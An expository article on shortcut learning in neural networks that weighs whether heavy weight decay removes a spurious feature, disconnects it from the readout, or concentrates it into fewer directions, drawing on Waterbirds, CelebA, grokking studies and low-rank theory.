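# Does heavy regularisation remove a spurious signal from a neural network, or concentrate it into fewer directions?

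## Shortcuts, weight decay, and what it means for a signal to be removed

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network bases its predictions on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network trained to classify photographs of animals may rely on the backgrounds, which can go unnoticed until an animal appears against an unusual one. Weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step, dates from the 1980s and is still a standard part of training. It is a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. That makes strong weight decay an obvious candidate cure for shortcuts, but researchers disagree about whether it works, partly because they mean different things by a cure.

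The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, mallards and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on its worst combination of bird type and background was 60.0%. The average barely reflects this failure because it weights each combination by its share of the training set. Waterbirds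 on land make up little more than 1% of the training images, so a network could get all of them wrong and still average nearly 99%.

The background in Waterbirds is a *shortcut*, an input feature that predicts the label in training but not after the data change. The bird is the *core feature*, which predicts the label both before and after. Definitions vary a little between papers. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, call a feature spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, adopt a definition that also requires shortcuts to be "easy to represent", a requirement that fits a coloured patch better than a forest. A network's *reliance* on a shortcut is how much its prediction changes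 when the shortcut changes and the core feature does not.

To ask where a shortcut sits inside a network, it helps to cut the network in two. Everything before the last layer turns an image into a list of numbers z, the *representation*. The last layer, or *readout*, takes a weighted sum of those numbers, and for a two-way choice the sign of the sum is the answer:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot z + b$$

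A *direction* is a vector u of length one in the space of representations, and the dot product u · z gives the amount of z that lies along it. A feature can lie along one direction or several, and a direction can involve many units. If fifty units change together in fixed proportion when the background switches from forest to lake, the background still occupies a single direction. It occupies several only if parts of it, such as the colour and the leafy texture, vary separately and move z in different directions.

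### Measuring the damage

Sagawa and colleagues sort images into one group for each combination of label and shortcut value, which gives four groups in Waterbirds. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest test accuracy among these groups. Computing it requires knowing the shortcut and labelling the test images for it, so it measures only failures that people have already thought of.

The same paper includes a second benchmark, built on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender, because 94% of the blond faces are women, according to Izmailov and colleagues. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, and an ordinarily trained network reaches 41.1% accuracy on its worst group.

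In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) work mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They give each class its own border colour, which appears around a training image with a set probability, usually 95%. They test on images with borders, images without borders, and plain grey images with borders. They also use CelebA, but with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, so their CelebA figures are not comparable with those for the hair-colour task.

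The smallest benchmark adds a shortcut to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Ortega (2026) trains a two-layer network to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, and attaches to each image a block of 196 extra inputs whose sign agrees with the label 95% of the time. The added signal occupies either four of those inputs or all 196, at the same total strength. Every test digit appears three times, once each with the shortcut aligned, absent and reversed, and accuracy on the reversed copies serves as worst-group accuracy.

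### Two kinds of weight decay

Write θ for the weights, g for the gradient of the training loss and η for the learning rate. The older way to regularise is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength. The penalty contributes λθ to the gradient, so one step of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g + \lambda\theta) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta g$$

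This is *coupled L2*, in which the gradient of the penalty passes through the optimiser together with the gradient of the loss. For plain SGD the coupling makes no difference, because the update multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and then takes the usual step.

It makes a large difference for Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and it divides the first by the root of the second. Under coupled L2 both averages include the penalty:

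$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m(g+\lambda\theta)}{\sqrt{v(g+\lambda\theta)}+\epsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed taking the penalty out of the fraction. The result is AdamW, and its *decoupled decay* acts on the weights directly. In the form that the PyTorch library uses, the rule is

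$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\frac{m(g)}{\sqrt{v(g)}+\epsilon}$$

If two weights are the same size, but one typically has gradients around 1 and the other around 0.01, coupled L2 under Adam with a small λ pulls the second towards zero roughly a hundred times harder, because Adam divides the penalty by the size of the gradients. Decoupled decay shrinks both by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for an optimiser that rescales weights unequally, no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. Even for SGD, the two are equivalent only without momentum, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025).

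A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser, and sometimes the software. Loshchilov and Hutter's original AdamW doesn't multiply the decay term by the learning rate, but PyTorch's version does. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same λ therefore decays the weights a thousand times faster in the original than in PyTorch.

The same λ can be a routine setting in one study and an extreme one in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical AdamW setting for training large language models. In Truong and Truong's AdamW sweep, which runs from 0.001 to 1.0, 0.1 counts as intermediate. Sagawa and colleagues, using SGD, treat it as a strong penalty on CelebA, where it is a thousand times the default for their network. In Ortega's experiments, it is near the top of the SGD range, which ends at 0.12, and far below the smallest nonzero AdamW setting,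 which is 1. These differences in λ can overstate differences in the rate of decay, which also depends on the learning rate. One of Ortega's checks compares SGD at 0.05 with AdamW at 20, a 400-fold difference in λ. At the learning rates used, those settings remove 0.5% and 2% of each weight per step, which is only a fourfold difference.

For this reason, *heavy regularisation* is best defined by its effect, as a penalty strong enough to raise the training loss visibly. Ortega follows the same logic and compares optimisers at equal training loss. Waterbirds is again the clearest example. When Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0, training accuracy fell from 100% to 97.6%, average test accuracy from 97.3% to 95.7%, and worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. They also had to lower the learning rate a hundredfold to keep training stable. As a result, λ, which sets the balance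 between penalty and fit, rose ten-thousand-fold, but the fraction of each weight lost per step rose only a hundredfold.

### The same answers from different insides

Accuracy is a poor guide to what a representation contains. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds that reached 73.8% accuracy on its worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% when the same kinds of birds appeared on a plain grey background. The representation contained enough information about the bird, but the background's contribution outweighed it on images where the two were mismatched.

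A toy version of Waterbirds shows what may have happened when a heavily regularised network stops making mistakes on mismatched images, or merely looks simpler inside. Let c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Let t and r describe the colour and texture of the background, each +1 if it looks like water and −1 if it looks like forest. On an ordinary picture, all three agree. The original network represents all three, adds them up, and answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. The other rows show networks that heavier regularisation might produce.

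| Network | Representation | Readout weights | Score, waterbird on water | Score, waterbird in forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (c, t, r) | (1, 1, 1) | +3 | −1 (wrong) |
| Elimination | (c, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Disconnection | (c, t, r) | (1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Concentration | (c, 2t, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | +3 | −1 (wrong) |

All four networks classify every ordinary picture correctly. Under *elimination* the shortcut is no longer in the representation. Under *disconnection* it is still there, complete, but the readout ignores it. Under *concentration* the shortcut is both present and used, but fewer directions carry it, one here where the original had two. (For real networks researchers estimate this number as an *effective rank*, a count of the directions that carry most of a signal's variance.)

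Worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish elimination from disconnection, since both networks classify the waterbird in the forest correctly. It also doesn't distinguish the concentrated network from the original, since both misclassify it. If somebody keeps the disconnected representation and fits a new readout to biased data, the predictions may well depend on the background again. This can't happen after elimination, because the representation no longer contains the background. If somebody deletes the colour direction from the concentrated network, the score becomes c and the forest error disappears. Deleting the same direction from the original network leaves the texture behind and produces a tie. Concentration alone therefore doesn't protect against the shortcut, but it could make a later repair much easier. Most real networks will fall somewhere in between, with a shortcut that is weaker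 in the representation, has smaller readout weights and is slightly more concentrated.

Researchers have four main tools for telling these cases apart. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on frozen representations to test whether they contain some piece of information, even if the network doesn't use it. *Ablation* removes a direction u from the representation z by replacing z with z − (u · z)u. *Steering* adds to a direction or amplifies it, for instance by replacing z with z + αu for a chosen strength α. With both ablation and steering, researchers measure how the predictions change. *Last-layer retraining* fits a new readout on frozen features, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it under the name Deep Feature Reweighting.

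A probe for the background is a fair test only on images in which birds and backgrounds are independent. The bird alone predicts the background on 95% of the training images, so a probe fitted and tested on those images would appear to find the background even in the toy network with elimination, which does not represent it.

A network can predict well for every group while its representation still carries the spurious signal. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) took a network trained to predict CelebA hair colour with GroupDRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy. When they froze its features and fitted a new readout on the ordinary biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% that an unprotected network gets in the same test. A probe recovered gender from the frozen features 92.5%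 of the time. This looks like disconnection, though Deng and colleagues warn that neither number proves how the original readout used gender. When they added a training penalty that pulls the average representations of men and women together within each hair colour, the new readout reached 64.1% and the probe fell to 72.2%, which is closer to elimination but still far from it. Language models show a similar pattern. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports that retraining the classification layer on biased data restored bias in every model it examined, and describes such debiasing as "superficial".

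A signal can also be spread out instead of concentrated. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines a method that assumes information about race, gender and age in face images is mostly in a few coordinates of the representation. Replacing 100 of the 512 coordinates lowered the accuracy of linear probes by less than 1%.

### What "removed" refers to

Writers use "removed", "eliminated", "abandoned" and similar words for all of these outcomes. Truong and Truong describe networks as abandoning shortcuts, based on accuracy on images without borders and the size of the weights. Neither measurement shows whether the border is still present in the representation. When Hong and colleagues write that regularisation can "eliminate" a shortcut, they mean disconnection, in which the shortcut's coefficient in a final linear layer goes to zero while the features feeding that layer stay the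 same. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses ablation, suppressing directions associated with the shortcut while the network is running, and this raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to 17.9 percentage points. The readout no longer receives the signal, but the earlier layers, whose weights have not changed, still compute it.

The disconnected network in the table would pass the kinds of test used by Truong and Truong and by Hong and colleagues, yet the whole background could still be recovered from it with a probe. A researcher who ran only the first two tests would report that the shortcut was gone, while one who ran only the probe would report that regularisation had done nothing to it. Much of the dispute over heavy regularisation comes from using different tests in this way. The rest is a real disagreement about what the penalty does, on which there are three views.

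Truong and Truong defend the removal view, that solutions built on a shortcut need larger weights than solutions built on core features, so steady weight decay eventually moves the network from the shortcut to the core features. On the concentration view, the weight penalty is smaller when a signal is carried along a few directions than along many, so a useful shortcut survives heavy regularisation but occupies fewer directions. On the readout view, supported mainly by Izmailov and colleagues, strong weight decay mostly changes how much weight the last layer gives to features, while the features themselves stay the same.

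## The view that regularisation removes the shortcut

The best argument for removal is that a shortcut solution may need larger weights than one built on core features. If so, weight decay will eventually make the weights too small for the shortcut but leave them large enough for the core features. Truong and Truong turn this idea into a theorem that also predicts how long the change should take. If they are right, a network that still relies on its shortcut mostly needs more weight decay or more training.

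### Shrinking from one solution to the other

Write V for the squared norm ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of all the weights. Truong and Truong assume that both kinds of solution fit the training data perfectly, that every shortcut solution has a V of at least V_sc, and that some core-feature solution has a V of at most V_st, which is smaller. They also assume that training reaches a shortcut solution first. Once it does, the training loss is zero and so is its gradient g. Apart from noise, only the decay term of the update is left:

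$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,V \approx (1-2\eta\lambda)\,V$$

V therefore falls exponentially, and the time it takes to get from V_sc to V_st is

$$T = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{V_{sc}}{V_{st}}\right)$$

Here γ is the fraction of V that disappears per step, which is proportional to ηλ, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Halving λ doubles the delay, but doubling the ratio of the norms adds only a fixed number of steps. Truong and Truong also prove a matching lower bound for optimisers that cannot shrink V by much more than a fraction γ per step.

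The theory is modelled on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly starts to get new ones right. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trace the discovery to Power and colleagues, who worked with small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had grokked this task and found that it computed the sums with a few waves and a trigonometric identity. This mechanism had been forming gradually, well before test accuracy jumped. Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, in which weight decay favours the circuit that uses its weights more efficiently. Truong and Truong put the shortcut in the place of memorisation.

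Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) give an example of the delay in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 using AdamW, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In a typical run, the network had memorised the half of the sums it was trained on by step 800, when V was about 3,900, and V later fell to about 300. Decay alone removes 0.2% of V per step, so a 13-fold fall should take ln(13)/0.002, or about 1,280 steps. The observed delay averaged 1,000 steps over ten runs. The researchers' own prediction averages 1,251 steps, but it combines a slower measured rate (0.14% per step) with a smaller fall in V. When the law's three-input formula was used to forecast the delay at the moment of memorisation, it was off by 35% on average.

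The theory predicts three regimes:

- With weak decay, training ends before the weights have shrunk enough, and the shortcut persists.
- With intermediate decay, the network learns the shortcut first and leaves it later.
- With strong decay, the weights never grow large enough to fit the data at all.

The boundaries depend on the optimiser. When Truong, Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with SGD at the same settings, the weights collapsed almost to zero and the network didn't even memorise the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with coloured borders, training lasts about 39,000 steps while the learning rate falls from 0.001 towards zero. Over that run, weight decay alone would remove about 2% of each weight at λ = 0.001 and about 86% at λ = 0.1. A transition driven by decay is therefore hardly possible at the low end of the sweep, but should be well under way in the middle.

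### Coloured borders

Truong and Truong's main experiment uses a small network with six convolutional layers and no normalisation. They trained it for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with each of seven values of λ, at the usual 95% match between border and class. Their main measure is clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images without borders.

| λ | Squared norm during training | Clean accuracy |
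|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | grows to between 5,000 and 14,000 | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The norms behave roughly as the theory predicts, but the accuracies do not. Clean accuracy should be highest in the middle rows, where the network is supposed to have stopped relying on the border, but it is highest with the weakest decay. According to a caption in the paper, clean accuracy peaks in the intermediate regime at about 58%, but in the accompanying results 58% is the bottom of the weak regime's range. The delay should also be proportional to 1/λ, but its correlation with that prediction was −0.43, a failure that Truong and Truong acknowledge.

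A second sweep holds λ at 0.1 and varies how often the border matches the class. Clean accuracy was 78.2% at a match rate of 50%, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2%, which is chance, at 100%. The paper also gives each network a score for shortcut reliance, apparently its accuracy on plain grey images with borders. At the 95% match rate the score was 0.7, where guessing would give 0.1. So after 200 epochs, a network in the middle of the intermediate regime had learned something about the objects but could still identify the class from the border most of the time.

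Larger networks fit the theory better. Truong and Truong trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 11 million weights, on the same data. One version had BatchNorm, which rescales each channel of activations to a standard spread across a batch of images, and another had no normalisation.

| ResNet18 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BatchNorm | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
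| Without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |

Here clean accuracy does peak in the middle, and the gain of almost ten points without normalisation is too large to dismiss easily. The four-point gain with BatchNorm is much less certain, because each figure comes from a single run and four runs of the small network at one setting had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

It is also unclear whether the gain in clean accuracy comes from reduced reliance on the border. Moderate weight decay often helps image classifiers by reducing overfitting, even on data with no planted shortcut. Truong and Truong don't report the same sweep on CIFAR-10 without borders, which would be needed to attribute the gain to the border. They also didn't test on images with the wrong border, which would reveal whether a network that uses the object still relies on the border too. Nor did they probe the network's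 representations, so the border signal may still be present but outweighed by other features.

A third version of the ResNet18 used GroupNorm, which is like BatchNorm but normalises groups of channels within a single image. Its squared norm fell by 67%, almost exactly as much as with BatchNorm (66%), but its clean accuracy was only 50.5%. Truong and Truong conclude that a shrinking norm is necessary for the transition but not sufficient. They suggest that BatchNorm, unlike GroupNorm, strengthens the decay on high-variance channels, which they take to carry the border. This is a guess, because they did not measure which channels carried the border.

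A more basic problem is that normalisation makes a network's weight norm hard to interpret. If a layer feeds into BatchNorm or GroupNorm, halving all its weights leaves the output practically unchanged, because the normalisation scales it back up. The network with the best clean accuracy at the 95% match rate is normalised, so its total norm is a poor guide to what it computes.

Truong and Truong also looked at layers separately. At λ = 0.1 in the small network, the squared norm of the last layer fell 45% from its peak and that of the first layer fell 31%. (The total norm grew by 73% in this analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it peaks and then decays at this setting.) They take the difference between layers to mean that the last layer drops the shortcut first and earlier layers follow. The same numbers are also consistent with the view that weight decay mostly changes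 the readout.

### Does a shortcut need larger weights?

The theory depends on V_sc being larger than V_st. If V_sc is smaller, weight decay favours the shortcut, and the logarithm in the delay law is negative.

Truong and Truong argue that shortcuts are expensive because they concentrate predictive power in a few directions, which then need large weights, while core features spread the work over many. The arithmetic supports half of this. Suppose a readout must produce a score of 1 from features of strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. The smallest squared norm that will do it is

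$$\min \|w\|^2 = \frac{1}{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots}$$

Using one feature of strength 1 incurs a regularisation penalty of 1, while using a hundred such features together incurs a total penalty of only 0.01. A single feature of strength 10 also incurs a penalty of 0.01, because the penalty depends on the total strength of the signal. Shortcuts are often strong. For example, a four-pixel border in a uniform colour covers 44% of a CIFAR-10 image, so probably nothing in the photograph itself can be detected with a smaller penalty.

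The paper is inconsistent about which solution has the lower norm. When Truong and Truong explain why training finds the shortcut first, and again when they extend the theory to language models, they say that the shortcut solution has the lower norm, so a network starting from small weights reaches it sooner. Their evidence for the opposite ordering is a set of norm ratios of up to 37. The 37-fold ratio is between CelebA networks trained at λ = 0.001 and at λ = 1.0, which have squared norms of 20,198 and 546. It reflects the expected effect of stronger decay on weight size and does not compare a shortcut solution with a core-feature solution.

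The ordering can still be explained. When the border matches the class on 95% of the training images, a network that reads only the border gets the other 5% wrong, about 2,500 images. To fit the data perfectly, as the theorem requires, it must also memorise those exceptions more or less one by one, which takes large weights. On this account, the network learns the border first because reading it needs only small weights, and weight decay might later remove the combination of border and memorised exceptions because the exceptions need large ones. This would also explain why the network never drops a border that is always right, since there are no exceptions to memorise.

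This version of the argument is closer to grokking, but with one important difference. In modular addition, a network under pressure to shrink its weights has to learn the rule before it can drop its memorised sums without failing on the training set. A network with a border can stop fitting the exceptions, keep using the border, and still be right 95% of the time. Heavy regularisation favours this outcome because it gives up some fit to the training data by definition. The result seems very similar to what Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds, where a strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy far more than training accuracy.

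The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only covers when the weights shrink. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 doesn't stop a network from using a shortcut. In a simple network without bias terms, it makes the scores smaller but leaves every answer the same. Any change in what the network relies on has to come from the loss gradient once the fit starts to get worse, and the theorem assumes that this gradient moves the network towards core features.

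Even for grokking, the same research group has since reported results that weaken the case for a link between the weight norm and the transition. Truong, Doan and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 59. After it had memorised the training sums, they rescaled its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen level, set relative to the norm at which the network groks without rescaling.

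| Norm held at | Median steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 times the usual level | 1,492 |
| the usual level | 4,077 |
| 1.15 times | 13,426 |
| 1.30 times | 27,925 |

The network learned the general rule at every weight norm tested. Learning was about 19 times slower at the highest norm than at the lowest, but the norm did not have to cross a threshold. The group had earlier reported that the slowest condition prevented learning, because those runs stopped at 20,000 steps. Rescaling the weights once and then leaving the norm free to change made little difference.

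In a transformer with LayerNorm, another kind of normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual level delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. Truong, Doan and colleagues also cite other work that found grokking with no weight decay and a growing norm. They conclude that the norm controls the timing of grokking only where it sets the scale of the network's output. This claim is much narrower than the one the shortcut theory needs, and it excludes most modern image classifiers and language models because they use normalisation.

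### Waterbirds and CelebA

Truong and Truong found no benefit from weight decay on photographs whose shortcuts were less artificial. They trained the small network on Waterbirds from scratch at six values of λ between 0.0001 and 1.0. The final squared norm fell from 937 to 276 as λ rose, but worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3%. On their smiling version of CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell slightly, from 89.1% at λ = 0.001 to 88.0% at 0.1 and 87.0% at 1.0. Average accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 90.2%.

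Neither task is a very good test. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-50 reached 60.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds, so a network stuck at 8% has probably learned little about birds. Weight decay can't move a network towards a core feature it can't learn. On CelebA, the worst group starts less than two points below the average, so there is almost no shortcut damage to repair.

Truong and Truong attribute both results to a lack of "clean norm separation". A task has clean norm separation if some quantity distinguishes shortcut solutions from core-feature ones, moves together with the norm, and switches sharply during training. They score this at about 1 for modular arithmetic, 0.5 to 0.7 for the coloured borders, about 0 for Waterbirds and −0.11 for CelebA. They say the theory is correct not to predict an improvement where the score is low.

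This condition sensibly limits the theory, but it comes close to restating the result, because one has to train the network to learn whether the switch is sharp. Truong and Truong leave predicting norm ratios from a task's properties to future work. Until that is done, practitioners can't use the score to predict whether weight decay will help with a new shortcut. The theory's predictions are also rather flexible. On CelebA, Truong and Truong count the steady fall in worst-group accuracy as the predicted ordering, although the theory's intermediate regime is supposed to free networks from shortcuts.

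### Robustness from large learning rates

Better evidence that a weight penalty can help comes from a study that was mainly about something else. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, wanted to know whether one setting could make networks both less dependent on shortcuts and easier to compress. They found that a large learning rate does both. Their main experiments use no weight penalty, but for comparison they also swept several other settings on a ResNet18, including L2 and L1 penalties. (An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, which tends to push many of them to exactly zero.)

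The experiments used three datasets with planted shortcuts. In Coloured MNIST, the colour of a digit predicts its class. MNIST-CIFAR pairs each CIFAR-10 photograph with an easy handwritten digit, and Double MNIST pairs a dim digit with a brighter one that usually matches it. The shortcut gives the correct class for 97.5% of the training images in Coloured MNIST and Double MNIST, and for 90% in MNIST-CIFAR. It does not help on the test images. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each sweep.

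| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% | 88.1–96.4% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% | 86.8–97.1% |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 24.7–46.1% | 87.6–95.9% |
| Focal loss (extra weight on hard examples) | 68.2–91.8% | 25.9–40.4% | 85.0–95.9% |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 46.9–48.3% | 96.7–97.8% |

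At its best setting, the L2 penalty came within three points of the best learning rate on Coloured MNIST, matched it on MNIST-CIFAR and slightly beat it on Double MNIST. Adding L2 to a high learning rate did best. These tests are stricter than Truong and Truong's because the shortcut is present and usually wrong. This table gives more support than the border sweep to the idea that weight decay can cure shortcut learning.

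The networks also became easier to prune. Barsbey and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of a network's neurons or filters and measured what share of its test accuracy remained. On Coloured MNIST, the average share rose from about 26% to 80% across the learning-rate sweep, to 76% with L2 and to 86% with L1. A separate index of how selectively neurons respond to the true class reached 0.87 with L2, compared with 0.64 with the learning rate alone. This suggests that L2 changed the representation as well as the readout. But some neurons can respond strongly to the digit while others still encode its colour, and easier pruning shows only that the network relies on few neurons.

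Barsbey and colleagues offer an explanation that contradicts the norm theory. They argue that large learning rates work because they make the weights and output scores grow *quickly*. Early in training the network follows the shortcut, so it classifies most images correctly but gets those where the shortcut fails wrong. As its scores grow, it becomes confident in these wrong answers, and the standard cross-entropy loss on them becomes very large.

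Exceptions to the shortcut take up a larger share of the loss as the network prefers the shortcut's answer more strongly. Suppose that 2.5% of the images in a two-class task are exceptions and that the network prefers the shortcut's answer by a margin k. Its loss is ln(1 + eᵏ) on an exception and ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on any other image. At k = 1, the exceptions contribute about 10% of the total loss. At k = 5, they contribute 95% of the loss and about four fifths of the gradient. Barsbey and colleagues found that, on several datasets, final accuracy was strongly correlated with the largest share of the loss that exceptions reached during training.

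If this is right, weight decay should hurt, because it keeps the scores small. L2 helped anyway, which suggests that it works in some other way, perhaps by penalising the weights too heavily for the network to memorise the exceptions one at a time. Either way, a smaller norm can't be the property that robust networks share.

### A decoy that weight decay defeats

The clearest success for weight decay complicated an experiment on other methods. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) studies methods that use masks, which mark the irrelevant pixels in an image. The basic method penalises a network when its output is sensitive to the masked pixels, and it usually includes weight decay. One of the paper's benchmarks is DecoyMNIST, in which every digit has a small grey patch in a randomly chosen corner. The shade of the patch indicates the class in training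 but is unrelated to it in testing. A network trained without regularisation scored 63.9% on average and 22.4% on its worst group, and the basic mask method raised these scores to 92.2% and 85.4%.

Ghitu and colleagues then tested how many masks the methods need. When they removed masks and kept the other settings fixed, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. They also varied the share of images with masks and the strength of the weight decay together. On DecoyMNIST, accuracy for four of the methods depended on weight decay and not on the share of masks. Accuracy was highest at the weight decay they had originally tuned and fell quickly on either side. They suspect that in much earlier work on such methods, weight decay produced most of the benefit that researchers credited to the masks, or was at least indispensable.

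The exception was their own strongest method, Cert-R4, which puts a guaranteed upper limit on how much the masked pixels can matter. With no weight decay, it reached 97.0% on average and 94.7% on the worst group, and it collapsed only when it had no masks. Ghitu and colleagues argue that weight decay does not distinguish between features that matter and those that don't, so a penalty heavy enough to suppress the patch also hinders learning the digit, whereas a penalty aimed at the patch does not. On a harder benchmark with coloured patches on images of skin lesions, masks mattered somewhat more, though weight decay was still among the most important settings.

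Regularisation should have failed on DecoyMNIST. The patch is always right in training, like the border that left Truong and Truong's network at chance, so there are no exceptions to learn from. The difference is probably that the patch takes larger weights to use than the border. Ten border colours are easy to tell apart, but to distinguish ten shades of grey in a small patch, the network has to turn a slight difference in brightness into a large difference in score, and do so in any of four corners. The digits themselves are easy to classify. DecoyMNIST may therefore be a rare benchmark in which the shortcut needs larger weights than the intended solution, as the removal view requires.

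## The view that regularisation concentrates the shortcut

The grey patch in DecoyMNIST is faint, but many other shortcuts, such as a wide coloured border or a lake behind a bird, are strong. On the concentration view, heavy regularisation could remove a faint patch yet leave a strong shortcut as almost the only thing a network uses. Weight decay in a network with more than one layer favours solutions that use few directions. It removes weak signals completely but only shrinks strong ones. The mathematics is solid for simple networks, but applying it to shortcuts is mostly an inference, because nearly all the researchers who worked it out used data without shortcuts.

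### Why two layers delete what one layer only shrinks

Consider a network of two layers with no activation function between them. Its output is ABx, where x is the input, B holds the first layer's weights and A the second's. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out what an L2 penalty on both layers does to such a network. They assume *whitened* inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. The problem then splits into separate small ones, each pairing one direction of the input with one pattern of outputs. The strength s of a pair is how closely the two go together in the training data. (Formally, the strengths are the singular values of the matrix of covariances between inputs and outputs.) For each pair, training has to choose a first-layer weight b and a second-layer weight a that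 minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$$

Only the product p = ab affects the output. For a given p, the sum a² + b² is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it is then 2|p|. The penalty therefore comes to λ|p|, and the best product is

$$p = \begin{cases} s - \lambda & \text{if } s > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It lowers every strength by λ and deletes whatever is weaker than λ. With a single layer, the penalty would be λp²/2 and the best p would be s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. This is because the single-layer penalty shrinks with p², so keeping a small enough part of any signal reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. With two layers, each unit of p adds λ to the penalty however small p is, so keeping any part of a signal weaker than λ adds more to the penalty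 than it takes off the error.

For whole matrices, the smallest possible penalty is λ times the *nuclear norm* of AB, which is the sum of its singular values. The penalty therefore favours few directions. For example, one signal with p = 3 has the same total squared size as two signals with p = 2.12 each, but the penalty is 3λ for the single signal and 4.24λ for the pair.

Whitening is needed only for the simple formula. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that for any differentiable loss, the L2-penalised and nuclear-norm problems have matching local minima, provided the nuclear-norm problem is limited to the ranks AB can reach. They also show that if training steps are infinitely small and the weights stay bounded, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training, so the pressure towards few directions begins long before training ends. Under further simplifying assumptions,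 AdamW settles at the same kind of solution with a different λ.

### An example with a strong shortcut

Suppose a network has several outputs, and three features with strengths of 3, 1 and 0.4 each predict a different pattern of outputs.

| Network | Shortcut | Core feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two layers, λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two layers, λ = 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
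| One layer, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| One layer, λ = 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

In the two-layer network, the milder penalty removes a sixth of the shortcut and half of the core feature. The stronger penalty removes all of the core feature but only 40% of the shortcut. In the single-layer network, the shortcut is exactly three times as strong as the core feature at any λ.

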